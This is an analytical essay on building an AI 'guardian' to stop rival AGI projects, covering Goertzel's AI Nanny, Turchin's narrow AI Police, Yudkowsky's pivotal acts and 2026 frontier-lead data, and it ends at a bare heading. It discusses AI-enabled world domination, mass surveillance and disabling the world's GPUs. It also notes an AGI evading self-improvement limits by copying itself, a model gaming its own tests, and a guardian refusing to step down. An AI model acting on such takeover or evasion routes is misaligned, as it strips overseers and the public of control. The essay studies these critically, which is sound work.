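# Installing an AI guardian before rival AGI projects succeed

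## What an AI guardian is and why it would have to come first

An AI guardian is an advanced artificial intelligence that has the task of preventing anyone from creating uncontrolled superintelligence, and the means to do so. Nobody has built one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers in this debate fear that AGI could quickly become superintelligence, because an AGI that understood its own program could improve it, become better at improving it, and so surpass its makers. The guardian has to stop an unrestrained AGI, meaning one whose builders set no reliable limits on what it does or how far it may improve itself.

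A laboratory that can make its own AI safe may still want a guardian, because its safe system does nothing about a dangerous one built by another laboratory. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) use "local" for methods that make a single system safe, and observe that most proposals are of this kind. A global solution has to cover every AI on Earth. They sort the candidates into four families: ban the technology, let the first powerful AI prevent all others, rely on a network of AIs that police one another, or merge humans with the machines. The guardian belongs to the second family.

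### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who works on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, called his version of the idea an "AI Nanny". *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) starts from the Singularity, the moment when self-improving technology outruns human understanding and control. Goertzel thought it was probably near and its outcome radically uncertain. He did not believe anyone could stop technology from developing, and nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would reliably respect human values. So he proposed a limited machine that would keep order while people worked on that problem.

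The Nanny would have general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", by which he means as far above humans as humans are above apes, a larger gap than the phrase suggests. Turchin and colleagues class this version as a form of superintelligence, with the same problems of control as any other. It would draw on powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in the physical world. It would control a massive contingent of robots and be linked to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. It would choose its actions by calculating which best served an explicit set of goals.

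Some of those goals are inhibitions, so the Nanny would strongly resist changing its own goals, raising its own intelligence rapidly, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. The rest are mandates, which would require it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods, to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to pursue its other goals, and to stay open to thoughtful people who suggested that it was misreading its instructions. They would also require it to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel admits that the 200-year limit is arbitrary, and that people might have to launch the Nanny again if the time ran out with the hard problems unsolved.

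Two publications from 2012 treat the ending differently. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) would have the Nanny give up control once people understand AGI design and ethics well enough, but they set no date. The journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity permanently.

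Readers doubted from the start that such a machine would hand over control. When Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared the essay on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long interest in AI risk, one commenter cited the British income tax, which Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and Parliament has renewed every year since. Another argued that the Nanny's goals conflict, because preparing a more intelligent successor takes research and prototypes, which are exactly the kind of threatening technology it has to block. A third suggested reading the prohibition as applying only to unauthorised work. That would remove the contradiction, but it would also give the Nanny the larger job of licensing all advanced AI research.

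### The five premises

Goertzel rests the case for trying on five claims:

1. Halting the exponential advance of technology is impracticable, even for those who want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. As technology advances, humans become less able to monitor it worldwide and to head off radically dangerous events.
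4. Creating an AI Nanny is significantly easier than creating a technology with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the fifth premise normative, a judgement about what is worth wanting, and the other four empirical. He considers those four likely but not certain. If they hold, the alternatives to a Nanny fail, because stopping is impossible, carrying on unsupervised gets more dangerous every year, and the ideal superintelligence is too hard to build in time. The fifth premise is the reason for making the Nanny temporary, so someone who rejects it could accept the other four and still want a permanent one. Goertzel concludes that trying to build a Nanny is "probably a good idea". He treats whether anyone can build one as a separate question, and guessed in 2011 that it would take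 a couple of decades of concerted effort.

The claim that a Nanny is the easier machine to build was immediately disputed. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of a fully friendly AI. Goertzel had already encountered the stronger objection that a Nanny is actually harder to build, and found it wholly implausible. He thought the hard part of a friendly superintelligence was keeping its goals fixed while it repeatedly rewrites itself, which a Nanny would be forbidden to do. An earlier comment in the thread that Althaus opened had argued that goals can drift even in a machine that never changes its own code, because the world changes and so do the definitions the machine uses to understand it. This point seems sound. It shows that a ban on self-modification provides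 less safety than Goertzel supposed, though not that the two problems are equally hard.

### Two ways to install it

One complaint Goertzel collected was that an AI Nanny would in practice require a world government. He half agreed ("OK, yes it would … sort of") and named two ways to get there. Some particular party could assert its power and create and install the Nanny "without asking everybody else's permission", or the most powerful governments could cooperate to a degree "beyond what we see today". The first can be called the unilateral route, in which one laboratory, state or closed alliance deploys the guardian without the others' consent. The second is the treaty route, in which the main powers agree to hold back their own projects and authorise one guardian.

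Goertzel found either route conceivable and was fairly hopeful about cooperation, which he expected to be much easier once world leaders clearly saw the dangers. His paper with Joel Pitt, published a few months later, is hard to reconcile with that hope. Goertzel and Pitt imagine an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes human-level AGI look close to the public and to governments. Some nations might then ban the work, but others would continue it for the benefits while worried politicians negotiated. Cheating would be harder to detect than with nuclear weapons, because a computing project, unlike a weapons test, has no physical effects that other countries can observe from afar. Goertzel and Pitt were arguing against a general ban on AGI, but their argument also counts against the treaty route, which would ban every project except one.

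The unilateral route requires other people to trust the builders, and Goertzel considers the worry that the builders might hide an override in the Nanny so that it obeyed only them. He answers that other people who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password. He also answers that an open, international and democratic process would make a hidden override less likely, which is really an argument for the treaty route. Goertzel and Pitt ask how the Nanny could come to power ethically, but do not answer the question. Turchin and colleagues do not settle it either. They think that a guardian may need a united world government before anyone can create it, and that no such government is likely to appear peacefully under present conditions. They think one might form if a country gained an overwhelming military advantage by means other than AI, or if an AI disaster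 frightened states into giving up their sovereignty.

### Why some writers want a single authority

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for an authority that can stop dangerous technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back. His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. This is physically impossible, but nobody knew that until physicists had worked it out.

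Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition, which is the world's present one, has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing and cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems where vital national interests are at stake. Actors have the usual wide range of human motives, so many follow their own interest and a few would destroy civilisation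 even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sees limited promise in holding back technology in general or in changing what people want. That leaves two governance gaps, one inside states and one between them. A race for superintelligence falls mainly into the second gap, which also includes other powerful actors. In a note, he describes a leading developer who must either launch an AI before it is safe or lose the lead to someone who will take greater risks. Better policing at home does not help with that choice, because the pressure comes from outside. It would help with Goertzel's other fear, that small groups can do more and more harm with fewer resources. The idea of a Nanny with worldwide surveillance and power over governments is attractive because it would close both gaps at once, although Bostrom himself does not propose an AI guardian.

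As far as the hypothesis goes, Bostrom is indifferent between strong multilateral institutions and, in theory, one superpower dominant enough to impose a stabilisation scheme on everybody else in an emergency. He is much more concerned about timing. International agreements can take decades, but the remedy could be needed soon after a danger becomes clear, or even before. Bostrom estimates that continuous monitoring of the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to about 140 dollars per person per year, so money may not be the obstacle, but surveillance on that scale would also take years to build. For some dangers, therefore, the mechanism has to be in place beforehand.

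Bostrom gives a reason to want a world authority, but he does not endorse one. The reason is stronger the more probable a black ball is. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also grants that a world authority could entrench a despotism or a bad ideology, with no rival left to show a better way, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

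### The bootstrapping problem

If the mechanism must exist before the danger does, an AI guardian is an awkward candidate, because it is itself built with the dangerous technology. The bootstrapping problem is that the guardian is meant to stop rivals, but something else must hold them back until it exists.

In an invented example, two projects are heading for AGI at the same speed, and the one that wants a guardian is a year ahead. Once it has AGI, it needs three more years to set the guardian's goals, test them and connect the system to surveillance and enforcement. The other project intends to run its AGI as soon as it works, which would be two years before the guardian is ready.

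| Year | Guardian project | Rival project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One year ahead | One year behind |
| 5 | Reaches AGI and starts turning it into a guardian | Needs one more year |
| 6 | Still testing and connecting | Has an unrestrained AGI |
| 8 | Guardian ready | Has run its AGI for two years |

The guardian arrives first only if the project's lead, plus any delay that something else imposes on its rival, is longer than the extra time needed to turn an AGI into a guardian. Here the lead is one year and the extra time is three, so the project needs either a lead of more than three years or a delay to its rival of more than two.

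Goertzel's essay covers the terms of this sum. He divides the technical difficulty into "AGI is hard" and "Nannifying an AGI is hard", and a rival has to overcome only the first. He expected nannification to be a fairly small problem for systems with explicit, readable goals, such as OpenCog, and a more serious one for an AGI whose designers only weakly understand its inner workings. Today's leading large neural networks are closer to the second kind, which makes *c* bigger than he hoped.

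His premise about difficulty does not help here either. It compares the Nanny with a reliably good superintelligence, but the Nanny's rival in the race is a superintelligence that nobody has made reliable. Goertzel and Pitt say it is unclear which of these two is easier to create. They describe one team working on a Nanny while another hurries towards a self-improving AGI, each with its own copy of the same open-source code. With shared code, *L* could be close to zero.

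A reader raised this objection in a comment titled "Too slow", posted when Goertzel's essay was new. While the Nanny's builders are still working out how to make it, the commenter argued, someone else is building an AGI too. The commenter called the result a coin toss and expected several human-level AGIs to appear at around the same time, some of them warlike, with no guarantee that the Nanny would be the strongest. This was an intuition without evidence, but the essay contains no reply to it. Goertzel came closest when he answered people who asked how the Nanny would notice a technology smarter than itself. He compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, which assumes that it is already installed and already ahead.

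Goertzel and Pitt advise starting serious AGI work early, while poor computers and programming tools still slow everyone down and before people who care little about ethics can rush ahead. That advice suited 2012, but it becomes less useful as the tools improve. After that, delaying rival projects takes either power or agreement. Bostrom remarks in a note that an actor able to impose its will on the whole world already amounts to a weak or latent form of global governance, and much the same is true of a group of states able to keep one another's laboratories idle. Both routes therefore require some of the guardian's power before the guardian exists. The plan is not simply circular, because restraining a handful of known projects for a few years takes less power than watching the entire world for 200 years. But the restraint has to come at the right time, and the project that most needs restraining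 may be one that nobody knows about.

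## Setting the guardian's job and the ability it needs

How long it takes to turn an AGI into a guardian depends on what the guardian has to do. Its purpose, preventing uncontrolled superintelligence, is too broad to design and test against, so a builder can divide it into five functions: finding AGI projects anywhere in the world, stopping them, continuing to do both as algorithms and hardware improve, resisting capture, and giving up power on stated terms. Each function requires different abilities, and although some shortfalls in ability would be obvious within days, others could stay hidden until it was too late.

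### The five functions

To find a rival AGI project, the guardian needs information about people and computers everywhere, and enough understanding of AI research to tell a dangerous program from a harmless one. Goertzel was not worried about getting the information, because surveillance technology was already advancing quickly for other reasons. Understanding the research looks harder. A company training a model to design drugs may buy the same chips and hire similar people as one training a general reasoner, so the guardian has to examine the work itself and judge where it leads. Innocent laboratories will complain at once if the guardian is too suspicious, but nobody will know that it has missed real projects until one of them succeeds.

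The required accuracy also rises with time, as more projects become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks that AGI will kill everyone on anything like the present course. His rough forecast in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is that five other projects will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading project can, and that weaker actors with smaller shares of the world's computing power will follow. Suppose a guardian has a 99 per cent chance of catching each dangerous project, independently of the others. With five projects, its chance of catching them all is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. With a hundred, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, the guardian would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of catching each one.

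To stop a project, the guardian needs power over whoever runs it. The police and courts can shut down a private laboratory in a cooperative country, but a secret military programme has the backing of a state. The difficulty therefore depends heavily on how the guardian comes to power. A treaty would give it authority, while a unilateral builder would have to make up for the lack of authority by giving the guardian greater ability. Failure is easy to see, because a project continues after the guardian has identified it.

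Keeping up with technical progress is a separate function because people can build AGI with less hardware as algorithms improve, and with cruder algorithms as hardware improves. Yudkowsky argues that restraint among the powerful only postpones the day when weak actors can build AGI, unless hardware and software progress both stop completely worldwide. A guardian must therefore stop both or improve along with them. To stop both, it would have to control chip factories and published research as well as AGI laboratories. If it improves instead, its abilities will change after people have finished testing it. An early sign of falling behind might be a project that the guardian discovered late, or only through an informant.

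A guardian that can close any laboratory in the world is also worth stealing, so it has to withstand outside intruders, its own builders and the government that hosts it. If one of them captured it, the visible sign would be uneven enforcement, such as never finding anything wrong in one particular country. But the captor would also control much of the evidence, so outsiders would need a separate way to check.

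Goertzel's terms for giving up power include a date, but they also require a more intelligent AI to take over, so somebody has to judge whether the successor is safe. Nobody could solve that problem when they launched the Nanny. The requirement to step down also conflicts with the requirement to resist capture. A guardian that obeys legitimate orders to retire needs a way to recognise them, and attackers will try to fake them. If it obeys nobody, thieves cannot use it, but nobody can retire it. A failure to step down would probably begin when the handover is postponed for a plausible reason.

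### Three designs

Goertzel's Nanny would perform all five functions with a single superhuman mind. Alexey Turchin, the lead author of the paper on global solutions, argues against this design in *Narrow AI Nanny*, a 2018 manuscript. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and this would apply to a superintelligent Nanny too. He describes a contradiction in which AGI must exist, because only powerful AI could police the world, but must not exist, because it is the danger.

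Turchin looks for AI that only partly exists in this sense. It might have no agency and merely extend human abilities, or it might derive from human minds copied into computers. The manuscript develops a different option, narrow AI, which lacks general intelligence and works only within a limited field. Narrow AI can still be powerful with enough data and other resources. For example, the machines Alan Turing designed to break the German Enigma cipher gave the Allies an information advantage during the Second World War.

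The resulting "AI Police" would identify people and companies engaged in forbidden research. It would have monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of such work and would look for early signs of danger, much as predictive policing software does with crime. Turchin says it would do what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots. He imagines that the secret service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the United States or China, would put it in place by using narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination. He does not recommend this plan, which he says would amount to starting a war against the whole world. He would much prefer a United Nations committee for preventing global risks, which would also need AI Police, so a treaty could authorise the policing system without a takeover.

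Yudkowsky has in mind an AGI with one large task, a "pivotal act". LessWrong's encyclopedia entry defines a pivotal act as one that settles a win for humanity or drastically raises the probability of one. The definition is deliberately strict, because researchers are tempted to stretch the term to cover whatever they already work on. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a pack of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

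By this definition, a pivotal act doesn't have to stop anyone. In one of the entry's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, giving them more than 800 years to work on AI safety in one calendar month. *AGI Ruin* uses the term more narrowly, for an act that prevents other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. The debate about guardians usually uses this narrower sense. The table compares how the three designs would handle each function.

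| Function | Goertzel's Nanny | Turchin's AI Police | Yudkowsky's limited AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find projects | A superhuman mind interprets worldwide surveillance | Narrow software monitors research centres and people | It may not need to identify projects if it can reach all their hardware |
| Stop them | Robots and connected infrastructure | The dominant state, or states acting under a treaty | One very large act |
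| Keep up with progress | It blocks threatening technology and may grow smarter only slowly | People must keep adding new tools | Nothing, unless the act has lasting effects |
| Resist capture | It strongly resists changes to its goals | It depends on the honesty of the state that runs it | It depends on whoever directs the AGI |
| Give up power | To a more intelligent AI within 200 years | No stated terms | The job ends with the act, but the AGI still exists |

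### Whether a weak AI could do the job

A cautious builder would want the least capable AI that could still do the job. In the LessWrong entry, the central question for limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if it did that act and not certain other things. It is easy to build a system that is safe but can't do the job. Google Maps, for example, is safe but doesn't prevent anyone from building AGI.

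Yudkowsky claims that no "pivotal weak act" exists. In such an act, an AI too weak to be dangerous would do something that people cannot already do without AI and that stops every other AGI project for a year or so. He reasons that stopping every other project takes a great deal of power, because the people running them do not want to stop and are about as capable as the people building the AI. If the builders knew how to stop the other projects themselves, they could do it now. Since they do not, they must rely on a system that can work out things they cannot, and such a system is too capable for weakness to make it safe. He also argues that they cannot give it only the abilities they want, because he expects the best methods for solving very hard problems to work on dangerous problems too, just as a method for driving red cars also works for blue cars.

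Yudkowsky illustrates the power required with the example of burning all GPUs, the processors used to train most advanced AI. He says he does not advocate this, and calls it a mild overestimate of what a pivotal act would take. Builders could not train an AI for such a task by trial and error alone, because people would notice if it failed a thousand times at disabling the world's AI hardware. They could let it fail a million times at harmless tasks, but the good behaviour it learned there would have to carry over to a dangerous task it had never performed.

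Part of the evidence for this claim is that people have looked for a weak act and found none, though nobody can search every possibility. The rest of the argument depends on the idea that people cannot stop AGI projects today because they do not understand how. But people sometimes fail at a task only because there is too much of it. For example, no agency can read every order for computer equipment in the world, although an ordinary clerk could judge most of them. Narrow software that read them all would give the agency more power without the kind of intelligence that Yudkowsky fears.

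That might be enough if the main powers had already agreed to hold back, since only lawbreakers would resist. It probably would not be enough against a rival of equal strength. The claim is therefore stronger for the unilateral route than for the treaty route. Yudkowsky would still expect the treaty to fail eventually, because lawbreakers would need less and less computing power.

Even a successful single act has another weakness: people can rebuild hardware. If an AGI destroyed every working processor but left the factories, chip designs and published algorithms, the danger would return once the factories had made enough replacements, and might return sooner if there were spare processors in storage. Destroying the factories too would delay the danger longer, but people can also rebuild factories. To prevent the danger from returning at all, the AGI would have to stay in service and act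 again whenever a rival project came close to succeeding. It would then be a permanent guardian and would need all five functions.

A defender of the single act could answer that it only has to delay rivals for long enough. If rebuilding takes five years, one act is enough if researchers need three years to make AGI safe, but not if they need twenty. Speeding up the researchers, as in the example of the fifty copied minds, reduces the time they need. But it doesn't slow down rivals, so the researchers would still have to finish before somebody else ran an unrestrained AGI.

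### Nearly the ability it forbids

A guardian able to find and stop any AGI project may need nearly the same abilities as the machines it forbids. It has to understand AI research at least as well as the people hiding it, and outwit opponents who adapt to its methods. This strengthens Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that building a safe Nanny may require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence whose goals remain good for humanity even as it improves itself. LessWrong's entry states the objection less cautiously than they do.

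They might be right, because a powerful machine told only to prevent AGI could do so by imprisoning every programmer or shutting down the electricity supply. To exclude these solutions and others like them, the builders have to tell the machine a great deal about what people value, which is already a large part of the Friendly AI problem. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the thread that Althaus opened, thought a Nanny looked even harder to build than a Friendly AI, because the usual difficulties applied with similar strength and the machine also had to carry out a specific wish.

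Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) are less certain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for making AGI safe. They agree that a Nanny would need precisely specified goals to stop other AGIs without harming human interests, but find it unclear how much easier these goals would be to define than those of an AGI with more freedom. They write that the proposal "seems to have promise", though it may not be possible to make it work, and they leave it out of the group of proposals they consider most promising. A Nanny's purpose is to stop other people from building an unsafe AGI, and several of the proposals they prefer, such as confining an AGI or building one that only answers questions, do nothing to prevent this.

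Before Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter appeared, Goertzel had already replied that a Nanny never has to keep its goals fixed through repeated rewriting. This removes one item from the list but leaves the job of defining the goals. His ban on actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them makes that job harder than it looks, because the Nanny has to predict what people would think if they had information they lack. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe almost the same question, whether humanity would have endorsed an action if it had known the consequences, as a feature of value learning, in which an AGI works out human preferences for itself. They list value learning among the long-term approaches to Friendly AI and say it still has many open problems.

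The ban on rapid self-improvement may not hold either. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AGI could treat such a restriction as an obstacle to its goals and get around it, for instance by creating a copy of itself without the restriction. They add that such limits could still help control less sophisticated AGIs, which gives builders a reason to keep the guardian as simple as its job allows.

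The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this argument was mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing with rivals of roughly equal strength, which the Nanny would not have. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain the argument in economic terms that do not require rivals, because extra resources are useful for nearly any goal. Even if Goertzel is right about a Nanny that is safely in charge, it would have near equals before it took control, when other projects were still close behind.

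Goertzel has a stronger argument when he says that the Nanny only has to be better than the alternatives. A temporary guardian can have goals that are merely tolerable, while a Friendly AI that settles the future for good has to get them right. How much this helps depends on which part of the problem is hard. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that performed its task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he believes that practically all of the difficulty is in achieving even that. If he is right, tolerable goals are almost as hard to achieve as ideal ones, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's "most, if not all" is about correct. If the hard part is defining an ideal future, Goertzel's shortcut saves a lot of work. Neither Yudkowsky nor Goertzel has measured how the difficulty is divided, which matters a great deal for the schedule.

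Turchin accepts the objection and gives up general intelligence. A narrow system has no broad goals that its builders must align with human values. Such a system can do much of the searching well, because software can look for known signs such as large purchases of chips or the movements of known researchers. It is less suited to finding new methods, because a system trained on past projects may not recognise them. Human experts would have to do that, and they would need to be as good as the people they were watching.

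A more serious problem, which Turchin admits, is keeping up with more advanced AI. If the world government that runs the AI Police avoids such AI, it may not foresee new dangers, but if it adopts it, it faces the control problem again. The narrow guardian therefore only postpones the problem that Muehlhauser and Salamon raise. That could be enough if the delay is long and people use it to work on safety.

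The narrow design also moves much of the danger from the machine to its owners. Turchin warns that a corrupt government could use the system for profit, and that an overcentralised police often has a blind spot at its centre. He suggests general transparency or a network without a centre might avoid this, but does not work out how. He also thinks a state that took over the world with narrow AI would more probably do so for nationalistic or sectarian reasons than to prevent superintelligence, so people with other aims could hold the guardian's role before the guardian existed.

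Time is also short, because Turchin expects a decisive advantage from narrow AI to last no more than a year. An owner with superior information could turn that advantage directly into AI Police, but one whose program was good only at military strategy would have to invent the policing system quickly. Turchin was writing when narrow AI was advancing and AGI seemed to be lagging behind. Since then the leading laboratories have concentrated on general-purpose models, so a builder can no longer assume that the narrow tools will be ready long before the general ones.

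### What a specification has to settle

Nobody can estimate how long a guardian would take to build until its specification answers these questions:

1. What counts as a forbidden project, and who decides the doubtful cases?
2. How many actors must the guardian watch, and how many dangerous projects may it miss?
3. Does the AI stop projects itself, or do states act on its information, and how much resistance must they overcome?
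4. Will it freeze progress in chips and algorithms or improve along with them, and who will check the improved versions?
5. Whose orders must it obey, whose must it refuse, and how will it tell them apart?
6. When does it give up power, to whom, and what happens if the conditions are never met?
7. Which functions need general intelligence, and which can people perform with narrow software?

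## Comparing the lead a builder has with the lead it needs

Once a builder has a specification, it can estimate how long the guardian will take and compare that with its lead, the time a rival would need to reach the builder's present capability. In symbols, the condition that the bootstrapping problem sets is

*L* + *D* > *c*

where *L* is the lead, *D* is any outside delay to the rival, and *c* is the time needed to turn a frontier model into a guardian.

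### The time budget

Suppose that training the guardian takes 6 months, testing it takes 12 and deploying it takes 3, and that the builder's lead is 4 months. The builder needs a lead of 21 months, so it is 17 months short. Its rival will have an equally capable model while the builder is still training the guardian, before the main tests begin. These figures are invented to illustrate the calculation, because nobody has ever done these jobs.

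The builder could save some time if governments set up the information sources and legal powers before the model exists, which might remove most of the three months for deployment. Testing is harder to bring forward, because it needs a finished model, and it can easily take longer than planned. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the system fails on trial 2,900 and they retrain it, they have a new system and must start counting again. Even 3,000 trials without a failure are weak evidence of reliability unless the trials resemble the real job.

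### If AI does much of the work

A laboratory with a near-AGI could use it to speed up some of this work. If a job takes *T* months by hand and AI can do a fraction *f* of it *s* times faster, the job takes *T*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) months with AI. The table applies this formula to the same example, with invented fractions.

| Job | Months without AI | Fraction AI can do | Months if AI is ten times faster | Months if AI is instant |
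|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the guardian | 6 | two thirds | 2.4 | 2 |
| Testing | 12 | half | 6.6 | 6 |
| Deployment | 3 | one third | 2.1 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | | 11.1 | 10 |

The total falls by nearly half but is still well above four months. Making the AI faster hardly helps any more, because people have to do the remaining work themselves or wait for it. Even if the AI worked instantly, the builder would have to hand over to it at least 17 of the 21 months' work, or about 81 per cent, to finish within four months.

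The builder may not be able to hand much of the testing over to AI. The AI most able to help is the one being tested, and its assessment of itself would be unreliable if it were trying to pass. The builder could use older models that it trusts more, but they would be slower and might miss what a more capable system was hiding.

The rival will probably have AI assistants too. If they double the speed of its research, it does four months' work in two, and the builder's lead shrinks to two months. The builder is then about nine months short instead of 17, so AI does reduce the outside delay the plan depends on. But AI would help less if it sped up the rival's work more than work on the guardian, which is quite possible. Someone trying to raise a model's capability can often check an idea against a score within days, while someone testing a guardian has to decide whether the tests are valid.

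### How long a laboratory stays ahead

Published figures rarely measure the lead the plan needs, which is how long a follower will take to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the newsletter writer scaling01, calls this the forward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Most figures are backward-looking because the forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on future chips, staff and methods. A follower four months behind by the backward-looking measure might need eight months to reach the present level of a leader that has just made an unusually large jump.

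The time a model keeps the top benchmark score comes closer to measuring the forward-looking gap. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In July 2026 it calculated how long each model had held the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed first for a median of about seven weeks, and all for less than 100 days. When a rival laboratory's model overtakes the leader, the leader's time in first place is an upper limit on the lead in released models, because the rival caught up within that time.

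This count is by model, however, and a laboratory's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was first continuously for more than six months. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. A laboratory's lead can therefore last longer than seven weeks, although no lead recorded since GPT-4 comes near 21 months.

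The leading laboratories were also very close in the autumn of 2026. In early September, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same score of 53 points on its Intelligence Index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then all released new flagship models within ten days.

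It was not obvious which of these models was best. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, noted that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting, but at the next setting down "everyone is tied at 62". In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks. When the ranking depends on the test and the setting, no laboratory has a lead it could safely use for a long conversion.

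### How far behind China is

A front-runner may hope to reach an understanding with domestic competitors and worry mainly about foreign ones. Most of the evidence here concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and many of the best of these models are Chinese.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been four months behind the leading models since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test was generous, because the open-weight model only had to come out ahead in 5 per cent of the resampled results. When Epoch required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 ECI points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

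The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave models 70 short tasks and some longer ones that involved breaking into simulated networks, one of which would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a leading model released four months earlier. On the long tasks, which require sustained planning, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI gives less weight to the long tasks because it has fewer of them, but a guardian or its rival would need to do that kind of sustained work.

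*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the same model about equal in general ability to one released six months earlier, and in cyber tasks to one released four months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated a smaller gap of three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

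In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap may have widened again since AISI's tests in the summer, but Epoch used a different index, so the two figures do not establish a trend.

| Measured by | Date | What it compared with the frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 onwards | Chinese models, general ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
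| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |

One figure seems to contradict all of these, but it measures a gap in test scores, not a length of time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who puts the best Chinese models just 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a test of reasoning and other skills, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. Scores also bunch together when a test becomes easy for every model. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5. On CAISI's own private programming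 test, they scored 41.7 and 80.1.

Private tests matter because developers can tune their models to public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, four months would become nearly eight. Epoch points out that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems, which would make their real lead longer. But the lead would shrink if a rival is also holding back systems, as it may be.

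### What keeps the gap small

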